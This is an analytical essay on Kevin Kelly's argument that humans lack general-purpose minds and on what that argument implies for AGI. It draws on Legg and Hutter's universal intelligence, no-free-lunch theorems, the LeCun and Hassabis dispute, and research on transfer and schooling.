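# Kevin Kelly's claim that humans lack general-purpose minds, and what it implies for artificial general intelligence

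## Kelly's argument and the meanings of "general-purpose"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that matches people across nearly the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Some writers set the bar at an ordinary adult, others at an expert in each field, and some also require that the system keep learning on the job. A specialist system is designed or trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained once on broad data and then used for many kinds of work. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, contrasted specialists such as AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) with language models, and concluded that AI had already become general.

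The American writer Kevin Kelly thinks that the goal of AGI rests on a mistake about people. Kelly helped launch the magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to the author's note to his 2014 Edge piece *The Technium*. In April 2017 *Wired* published his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, in which he makes five objections: intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing; humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs; cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials; no dimension of intelligence is infinite; and intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs. The second objection is discussed here.

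### The argument step by step

Kelly's case for it takes two paragraphs, which come down to four steps.

1. Human intelligence evolved over many millions of years to keep one species alive on one planet. It is a very specific kind of intelligence, and on a map of all possible minds it would sit in a corner.
2. That map has no general-purpose position. Human minds do not stand at the centre with the specialised ones ranged around them.
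3. Nothing born or made can be the best on every dimension at once. Designers can only trade one strength against another, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a mind built for that thing.
4. AIs will therefore be many specialised minds, most of them unlike ours, and none of them general-purpose.

In his first objection, Kelly treats intelligence as a bundle of many modes of thinking, such as deduction, spatial logic and long-term memory, whose strengths vary between species. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in most other respects. Kelly finds no evidence of a single scale for ranking the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus.

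Even if he is right about that, the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps, because a mind's place on the map is different from the range of problems it can solve. A master key has a shape as specific as any other key's, but it opens every door in the building. Similarly, evolution may have produced a very particular kind of mind that is good at a great many things.

So the argument depends mostly on step 3, a maxim Kelly borrows from engineering. He offers no measurements to support it. He defends it by saying that he sees no evidence that thinking escapes the trade-offs found everywhere else, and he adds that people have not yet invented enough kinds of minds to see the full range of possible ones. That second remark should make us less confident either way.

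He also compares artificial minds to industrial machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class outdo any individual at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does. Kelly expects that artificial minds together will likewise exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better."

This comparison changes the standard from step 3, where the do-everything mind has to compete with the best specialist at each task, to one where the machine has to compete with an average person. A system could lose to specialists at every task and still beat the average person at all of them. The comparison is also odd support for the view that humans are specialists, because the human in it gets by as an all-rounder who runs, lifts and cuts, but does each less well than the machine built for it.

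Kelly concedes that people can imagine, and even build, a "Swiss-army knife" type of thinking that does many things passably but none very well. His list of 26 possible minds includes a general problem-solver without self-awareness and a mind like a human one, only faster, which he calls the easiest AI mind to imagine. This faster mind would match people at everything and beat them wherever speed counts, so Kelly needs a reason to leave it out of his forecast.

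Kelly's third objection is that the material a mind runs on shapes what it can do well in real time. He infers this from the limits of real machines. In theory, any universal computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. Very human-like thought would therefore need very human-like tissue, he argues, and at that point it would be cheaper to make a human. But this objection concerns how a machine thinks, and AGI as defined above requires only that it get the same jobs done. A silicon system might do that even if it thinks in an alien way.

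### Three meanings of "general"

How much Kelly's conclusion asserts depends on which of three things "general" means. The most demanding is universal intelligence: good performance in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave it a formula. (Shane Legg went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind.) They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the exchange goes on. The agent's score is

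$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward in the same way;
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
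- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the sum of its expected rewards over all these environments, each multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

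An environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty bits has about a millionth.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward in one complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations and acts at random one time in ten. People might not score well either. Legg and Hutter write that much of the human brain is "quite specialised" because it processes signals from the human senses, and they leave open whether some learning algorithms would do better. If "general" means universal, Kelly's premise about humans is respectable, and Legg and Hutter had suggested much the same ten years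 before him.

Kelly's conclusion about AI, however, becomes nearly trivial. No agent can be the best in all environments, since one can rig a game against any strategy. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. Any intelligent player will still be answering "Yes" in the thirteenth round, when that answer gets the player shot. An agent built for this one game would answer "No" in that round and survive. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about averages over all possible problems.

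Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is an ideal all-rounder in that it has the highest possible $\Upsilon$, though it does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and no computer can run it exactly. Its existence in theory counts against a literal reading of step 2, that the space of minds has no general-purpose position. Kelly could reply that this position depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice can change the ranking of agents, and they have no elegant way to single out the right one. All this has little bearing on AGI, because nobody expects AGI to win every game that a computer could generate.

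In a second sense, a mind is general-purpose if it can learn a very wide range of tasks, given enough time, memory and data, regardless of what it can already do. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with Garry Kasparov, the chess champion whom Deep Blue beat. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Kelly's trade-off is a weaker argument against a general learner. Someone who spends ten years on the violin has fewer years left for surgery, but this does not show that the person could only ever have learned the violin. Kelly is right that real minds have limited time and memory. To argue from this against general learners, he would have to show that these limits stop a learner before it has learned a useful range of tasks, and he does not estimate when they would. The later public dispute between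 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis is largely about whether people count as general in this sense.

Finally, human-range generality is competence across the tasks that people can do or learn to do. This meaning is the closest to AGI, and it makes Kelly's conclusion a substantial prediction that a single working system could refute. Steps 1 and 2 do not support that prediction, because if human intelligence sits in a corner of the space of possible minds, an AI needs to cover only that corner to have this kind of generality.

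Step 3 also needs a further premise to reach the conclusion. Chess programs now play far better than any person, so a do-everything system could be worse at chess than the best specialist and still beat the human champion. The same could be true in every other field without contradicting Kelly's maxim about trade-offs. The prediction follows only if generality would weaken the system so much that it fell below human level somewhere important, and Kelly does not argue for this in 2017. He also does not specify who "we" are in "all we do". Matching the best person at each task is much harder than matching one average person, and no human being can do it.

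### Kelly's statements before and after 2017

Kelly had already made the claim before the essay, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015), his answer when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He wrote that human intelligence occupies a small corner of the possible kinds, and that people call it general-purpose because it can solve more kinds of problems than any other mind they have met. This is a valid comparative sense of the word, though Kelly expected it to lose its force as people built more synthetic minds. The 2015 piece doesn't include the engineering trade-off, which he added two years later to explain why a broad artificial mind should be worse at each job than a narrow one.

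Kelly still expected many kinds of mind after language models arrived. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, which he wrote in November 2024 and posted on The Technium in 2025, he insisted on speaking of AIs in the plural and wrote that none would think like a human. He also predicted that commercial AIs would each combine dozens of types of artificial intelligence, and that hundreds of specialised species would exist alongside them. But if one product contains dozens of types and hands each job to the right one, its users may reasonably call it a single general system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect societies of agents instead of one general-purpose mind, and they call the result AGI.

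In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), Kelly compared intelligence to a chemical compound. He asked ChatGPT to propose its elements and got 49, arranged in columns by family, such as perception or reasoning, and in rows by the stages of a thought. He wrote that different mixtures will produce thousands of types of possible minds. The table is weak evidence, because a language model suggested the entries and Kelly himself suspects that many of them are not distinct and that others are missing. The analogy also doesn't count against general minds, because it allows a single system to contain every element of human thought.

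By March 2026 his reasons had changed. In *Three Modes of Cognition* Kelly divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense (a grasp of how physical things behave) and continuous learning. Language models, he writes, already greatly exceed humans at the first, and one of them "can deliver a whole country of PhD experts." But they lack a reliable world sense, and they do not learn from their mistakes. If a user corrects ChatGPT, the correction is lost by the next conversation. Kelly considers this inability to learn a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers. Engineers do not yet know how to build the two missing abilities, and he says that nobody knows whether current designs can achieve continuous learning. This is a much weaker obstacle than a law of trade-offs, because someone may find out how to build them.

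He has also become less sure that intelligence has more than one dimension. He stated this flatly in 2017, but in *Without a theory of intelligence* (August 2026) he wrote that we don't know whether it has one dimension or many. A month later, in *Robot Basketball*, he described a bet he had made earlier in the year that robots would not beat the best professional basketball players by 2040, and predicted that specialised robots would be more useful than general humanoid ones. The hard part of basketball, he explained, is combining shooting, sprinting, jumping and dribbling "without too many tradeoffs", and humans show that one body can do it.

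In his most recent posts, Kelly no longer flatly denies that any AI will be general-purpose. In *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026), he still expects thousands of species of artificial minds, most of them built for dull niche tasks, but he includes "general purpose everyday AIs" among them. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, from the same month, he calls the current frontier models generalists. In *Slop Style*, from later that autumn, he describes AI agents that turn scientific papers into good music videos. This work requires an understanding of the science and the skills of a composer, lyricist, choreographer and cinematographer. Few people could even try it, and Kelly calls it a job for a superhuman.

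He still defends an economic version of step 3. In *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), he imagines that everyone has an AI "genie" that does whatever its owner asks. People still hire one another's genies because their own do some jobs slowly, expensively or badly, and a few jobs are nearly impossible for them. Under those conditions, specialists could still be in demand even if one system matched people at everything people do.

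## Whether human minds are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, shares Kelly's view that humans lack general-purpose minds. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his colleagues at Meta disliked the term AGI because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized." In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he gives an evolutionary reason much like Kelly's, which is that human intelligence evolved to be whatever was useful for the survival of the species. He adds that if it were general, people couldn't buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

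But LeCun does not accept Kelly's conclusion. In the same conversation he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, though he wouldn't call such machines general.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun told a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general because they can only consider problems they can imagine. He again used chess as his example, saying that people "suck" at it because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

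Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because they are approximate Turing machines and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

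So the two men agree that humans do not have universal intelligence. They disagree about whether humans are general learners.

The Turing-machine argument does little to show that humans are general learners. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a single such machine can carry out any computation if given the right instructions. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, but so can a laptop with enough storage, and a laptop without learning software learns nothing. A general learner has to work out the right instructions from experience, which is much harder than following them.

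Chess and the 747 are better evidence, because they show people succeeding at tasks evolution never selected them for. They are partly evidence about groups, though, since no individual could have designed a 747, which took thousands of engineers and a century or so of earlier work. Still, each of those engineers had to learn something no forager needed, such as aerodynamics or metallurgy.

### How far the limits of time and memory reach

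Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, answered Hassabis directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They add that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

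Kelly had already made the objection about time and memory in his 2017 essay, where he traced the belief in "maximum general-purpose thinking" partly to the idea of universal computation. He was arguing against the hope of running human-like minds on silicon, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues aim the same objection at claims about the brain. It works in both cases, because a theorem about machines with unlimited resources implies very little about what a person can learn in eighty years.

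It doesn't follow that people can learn only a narrow range of useful things. A rule that turns ten yes-or-no facts into a single yes-or-no answer must cover 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, or roughly 1 followed by 308 zeros. With 300 facts, the table of answers for one rule would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorise its whole table. LeCun makes a similar point to Manyika when he says that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random.

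The sliver is therefore tiny for every physical system, including ants, people and any AI, so it doesn't show which of them is more general. To compare them, we would need to know how many problems each can learn to solve, counting only problems that have a pattern and are worth solving.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely mainly on examples. They note that many animals do things that humans cannot do at a high level, such as echolocation. They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. But these examples concern how well people perform, while the dispute is about how many things they can learn. Carlsen did learn chess, and some blind people learn to find their way by the echoes of their own tongue clicks, although bats are far better at it.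 According to Fast Company, many of LeCun's critics reply that people can be generalists without being the best at every task.

The claim about blind spots is harder to assess, because anyone who can name a blind spot has partly overcome it. People have found quite a few. LeCun brings up the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of cities grows. Nobody can solve a large case in their head, but people can state the problem, prove theorems about it and write programs that find good routes. There may well be other problems that no human could formulate. If so, human intelligence is not universal, but it could still be general, since that requires only a very wide range.

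Goldfeder and colleagues also object that calling humans general is circular, because people who do so define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks humans are general in an absolute sense. Human-range generality is explicitly defined by a human standard, so the species meets it by definition, but individuals do not. The same paper points out that most educated adults cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, and nobody has time to master every trade.

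The paper concedes a good deal to the remaining idea, that humans are general learners. It grants that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and it proposes the speed of learning new tasks as a better goal for AI than AGI. Its disagreement with Hassabis is then largely about how wide a range has to be to count as "general".

### A mind made of specialised parts

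Evolutionary psychologists have worked out Kelly's first step in more detail than he has. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the mind as a set of information-processing machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. Selection could build circuits only for problems that recurred and affected how many offspring people had, such as recognising faces, acquiring a language or avoiding disease. Dung disgusts people because it can make them ill, but it attracts a female dung fly because her larvae eat it. Cosmides and Tooby reject the view that a few all-purpose mechanisms, such as "learning" or "induction", explain nearly everything in the mind.

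Tooby and Cosmides (2015) attack the same view, which they describe as the assumption that the mind consists "predominantly" of general-purpose mechanisms. The mind could still have some general-purpose mechanisms even if that assumption is wrong. The argument from selection is also less decisive than it looks, because if our ancestors' surroundings kept changing, the ability to learn unfamiliar things would have helped them survive.

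Even if the mind is a large collection of dedicated circuits, Kelly's premise still needs those circuits to have a narrow reach, and Cosmides and Tooby do not think they do. They agree with the nineteenth-century psychologist William James that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. They also grant that people can learn mathematics, drive cars and use computers, which no hunter-gatherer had to do, and explain these abilities as by-products of circuits that evolved for other purposes.

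Evolutionary psychologists and Kelly both compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, but to make opposite points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes the human mind as "sort of a Swiss Army knife" and credits the comparison to Steven Pinker. In that comparison, each mental module is a proper tool, like a corkscrew or a nail clipper, and the mind can do many things because it has many tools. Kelly uses the knife as an example of a tool that does none of its jobs very well. Critics of the modular view prefer to compare the mind to the human hand, a single implement that can poke, prod, pull and push, according to Scientific American's *Human cognition is more than a legacy of our Paleolithic past*. This disagreement over modules is about how the mind is built, and a mind of either kind could have a wide range of uses.

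### The general factor in test scores

Intelligence tests seem at first to support the idea that human minds are general. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, mental speed and other skills. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with correlations between pairs of tests from 0.16 to 0.62, and a single general factor captured much of this pattern.

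The obvious explanation for a general factor in test scores is a single ability that every test draws on, but at least two others fit. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise from many small, independent processes if each test uses a large sample of them. For example, if there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50 at random, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, although no process is common to all the tests. Another explanation is mutualism, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Abilities may start out separate and strengthen one another during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

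A more basic problem with using the general factor as evidence here is that it describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same mind, there would be no differences for it to describe, however much that mind could do. The general factor is slight evidence against a strong trade-off between mental abilities. If people could improve their memory only by weakening their reasoning, those who score higher on one should tend to score lower on the other. Even so, good health or a good education might raise all of a person's scores and hide a trade-off.

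### Transfer and schooling

If the mind had one all-purpose faculty that grew stronger with use, practice at one task should improve performance at very different ones. Psychologists have been looking for this effect, called far transfer, for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and told them the correct area after each guess. The practice helped less when they judged other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training on one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two have elements in common.

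More recent evidence points the same way. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise their analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The programmes trained people in working memory, music, chess, video games or games that involve exercise. On average, training appeared to improve performance on only loosely related tasks by 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to just under two points on an IQ scale. But some studies compared trainees with people who had done nothing, so the trainees may have done better because they expected to. When Gobet and Sala kept only the studies whose control groups had done some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was 0.00. Training did improve performance on closely related tasks.

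The result for chess alone is less certain because it rests on only three samples with suitable control groups. There are also some exceptions elsewhere. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a review of nine studies, found that a few game-based programmes improved children's fluency in maths or their behaviour in class, but others did not.

Schooling looks like a much bigger exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets, with 615,812 people in all, and found that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. Children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer anyway, so the studies they included had to separate cause from effect, which they did in one of three ways:

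- Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year in school was worth 5.23 points.
- Others used changes in the law, such as a Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory schooling and reached different districts at different times. These gave 2.06 points per year.
- The rest compared people with different amounts of education after adjusting for an earlier test score. These gave 1.20 points per year.

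*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists these three figures and casts doubt on the last. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the advantage that the better-educated group had from the start.

A rise in IQ scores need not mean a rise in general ability, either. Ritchie, Bates and Deary compared three statistical models of their Scottish data. In one, schooling raised the general factor, which then raised all the test scores. In another, it raised the general factor and also improved two skills directly. In the model that fitted best, schooling had no effect on the general factor and directly affected seven of the ten tests. The data come from a single group of people, and the analysis relies on adjusting for an early test. But the result suggests that school teaches a broad set of skills, which would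 be consistent with weak far transfer.

None of this shows that people aren't general learners. Chess lessons may not improve a child's mathematics, but the same child can learn both. Similarly, installing a chess program on a laptop doesn't improve its spreadsheets, but the laptop can run both programs. Gobet and Sala's example of far transfer is studying algebra to get better at Chinese. This probably doesn't work, but many schoolchildren in Shanghai know both subjects.

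Thorndike and Woodworth noticed part of this gap themselves. They pointed out that they had measured how well people performed a second task, and that practice at the first might still have helped people learn the second faster.

Learning many fields is slow when skills transfer weakly between them. If a chess player who takes up the law has to start almost from scratch, the number of fields anyone can master depends on how many years they have. This explains why adults end up as specialists, and it supports a milder version of Kelly's premise, in which people become specialised through what they spend their time on. An AI system that could learn much faster than a person, or copy what another system had learned, would not face the same limit.

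## Whether a general mind must lose to specialists

Kelly gave no evidence for his maxim about trade-offs. Other writers have tried to supply some, and several cited the "no free lunch" theorem, whose name suggests such a trade-off.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods, which look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. A delivery company might try out different routes, for example, and note what each one costs. A problem, in their sense, is any rule that gives every option a cost. They proved that for any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

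$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where

- $f$ is a problem, and the sum runs over every possible problem;
- $m$ is the number of different options that the method has tried;
- $d_m^y$ is a list of the costs it found, in order;
- $P$ is the probability that the method finds exactly that list.

The totals match for every possible list of scores, so any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that always moves towards better-scoring options does no better on average than one that moves towards worse-scoring options or one that picks at random. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on the rest.

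Wolpert had published a similar result about learning from examples a year earlier. A small case shows why it holds. Suppose a learner has to label four objects 0 or 1. It has seen the labels of two of them, both 0, and must guess the other two. The table shows what percentage of the unseen labels each guess gets right.

| True labels of the unseen pair | Guess 0, 0 | Guess 0, 1 | Guess 1, 0 | Guess 1, 1 |
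|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1, 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average if all four pairs are equally likely | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average if "0, 0" has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

If all four pairs are equally likely, the labels already seen don't help, and every guess averages 50% accuracy. But if objects of this kind usually have the same label, the learner that expects the pattern to continue averages 80%.

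The theorem therefore does not limit a learner suited to a world with regularities. Wolpert and Macready wrote that nobody in practice faces problems spread evenly over all the possibilities. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that he uses the even spread as a tool for proofs, not as a description of the world.

The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a specialist does no better than a generalist or random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Every method must do badly on some problems, but a broad learner can do badly on patternless ones, which nobody needs to solve. Kelly's argument requires that getting better at one useful task, such as medicine, makes a mind worse at another, such as law, and the theorem doesn't imply that.

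Still, a learner has to suit the particular regularities the world has, so it isn't enough that the world has some. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Working scientists would side with the first, but Wolpert writes that nobody has formally stated the assumption that would justify this choice.

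Some experimental evidence suggests that very different problems share regularities. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trained a type of neural network designed for images on tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were wrong, but it still predicted well. They attributed this almost entirely to a preference for simple patterns, which helps with tables as well as images.

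They also combined two image classifiers, a small one that did better on small data sets and a large one that did better on a large data set. The combined system had a built-in preference for the small classifier and did well in both cases. Combining the two designs removed the trade-off between them in this case, although running two networks takes more computing than running one.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the price of breadth

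The AI researcher François Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to support a view similar to Kelly's. In a 2017 essay arguing that AI could not rapidly improve itself without limit, he wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this for a fact from the theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers the theorem trivial, was "profoundly annoyed" to see anyone draw conclusions about AI from it.

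Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a longer answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares ways of predicting a biased coin. A specialist predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect if the coin really does land heads 73% of the time. A more general predictor uses Laplace's rule, which says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails the chance of heads on the next flip is

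$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 73 heads and 27 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 74/102, or about 72.5%, so the general predictor is now almost as good as the specialist on the specialist's own coin. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, then after 7 heads and 93 tails the general predictor gives heads about 8%, while the specialist still gives it 73%. People are more general still, because they would soon notice a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only converge on a one-in-three chance of heads.

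In this example, the general mind is slightly less accurate than the specialist at the start and almost equally accurate later. Yudkowsky grants that the specialist's advantage could matter if a lot depended on the first few flips. The advantage could also last much longer in a subject like surgery, where there is far more to learn than a single number. So his example shows that a general mind's disadvantage can be small, but not that it usually is.

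Chollet later used the theorem more carefully in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The theorem assumes an even spread of problems, and he accepts that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit that assumption. He still calls human abilities general only in a limited sense, and he compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and they can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but they are useless on the surface of Venus. An AI with a similar range of mental abilities could well count as AGI, even if it did very badly on problems far outside that range.

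### The argument from evolution

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to support Kelly without relying on the theorem. In July 2017 he proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that would apply to evolution, learning and engineering. He argued mainly by analogy with an organism fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such creature is possible, because a mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in another. Hoel concluded that specialists would likewise outcompete any general intelligence. He cited experiments by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games.

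The analogy sets a very high standard, since the imaginary organism has to beat every specialist in its own niche. Humans fall far short of that, yet they have spread over most of the planet's land. A blogger called Kaura makes this point in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel on the blog Hypermagical Ultraomnipotence. Kaura writes that although tardigrades, which are tiny animals, may survive disasters that would wipe out humans, people can rid a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades can't rid one of people.

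Kaura mainly argues that many limits on human thought come from biology. A bigger brain would need more energy, give off more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for getting on in a group, where being likeable is sometimes more useful than being right. An AI would face none of these constraints. It might also be able to switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other, which people can do only to a small extent.

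Hoel and Kaura disagree about how often mental abilities conflict. Hoel compares them to sliders, where raising one usually lowers others, and cites savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others. Kaura replies that in most people the abilities rise together, and that some savants have no obvious impairment. Evidence from test scores slightly favors Kaura's view.

Kaura accepts that artificial minds will face their own trade-offs and admits that we don't know where they lie. Computers need electricity, memory and training data, which could limit them as much as the birth canal limits human brain size. But the reply removes any reason to assume that the limit falls at the human level.

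Hoel, who did most to develop Kelly's maxim, no longer thinks it rules out AGI. In a note added to the essay some years later, he wrote that individual AI agents could now do very well across multiple tasks, and that he expected to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He kept his principle and still thought that true superintelligence was impossible.

### The argument from a fixed budget

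Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem but restate it as a better argument, one about resources. If two systems have the same finite amount of energy, the one that uses it on a few tasks should beat the one that spreads it over infinitely many, because each task then gets almost none. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose designers fitted its training and architecture to the single task of predicting protein structures. They think an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

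This argument succeeds against universal intelligence, where the number of tasks is infinite. AGI involves a long but finite list of tasks, so the share of effort for each doesn't shrink to nothing. The argument also leaves out effort that tasks can share. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort for 100 tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, each gets one unit. If 60 units go to things every task needs, such as reading and basic reasoning, each task benefits from those 60 plus 0.4 of its own. A specialist that gets all 100 units may still do better, but it no longer has a hundred times as much effort behind it.

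A developer who can sell a general system for thousands of uses can afford to spend far more on it than anyone would spend on a system that specializes in, say, Portuguese inheritance law.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They write that as computing power grows, the designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

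They also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and used the right one for each job. This concedes a lot, because such a system could still be AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI would have SAI if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't have to master all of these at once, and they would measure it by how quickly it learned new skills. They suggest using self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and a world model, which lets it simulate what might happen before it acts. They don't settle which tasks count as useful.

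SAI is a strange goal for people who think generality is a myth, because it covers everything humans can do and more. A system that achieved it would be a general learner in the ordinary sense. Someone could copy it a thousand times and train each copy for a different job. The copies would look like the many specialised minds that Kelly predicts, but they would all have started as the same general mind.

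The advice to use separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry is about how best to use limited resources. It doesn't imply that a single AI couldn't do both jobs better than people do.

### Worse than a specialist or worse than a person

Some invented scores on two tasks make the difference clear.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 40 |
| Specialist in A | 95 | 5 |
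| Specialist in B | 5 | 95 |
| Generalist | 80 | 80 |

Kelly's maxim is true here, since the generalist scores lower than the specialist on each task. But it also scores twice as much as the person on both. Breadth lowers the generalist's score by 15 points. The specialists are 55 points ahead of the person, so breadth would have to lower the score by more than 55 points for the generalist to fall below human level.

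Kelly's maxim matters most for jobs where the best specialist AI is only slightly better than people, because even a small loss in performance from being general would make a general system worse than people. But such jobs become rarer as specialists improve.

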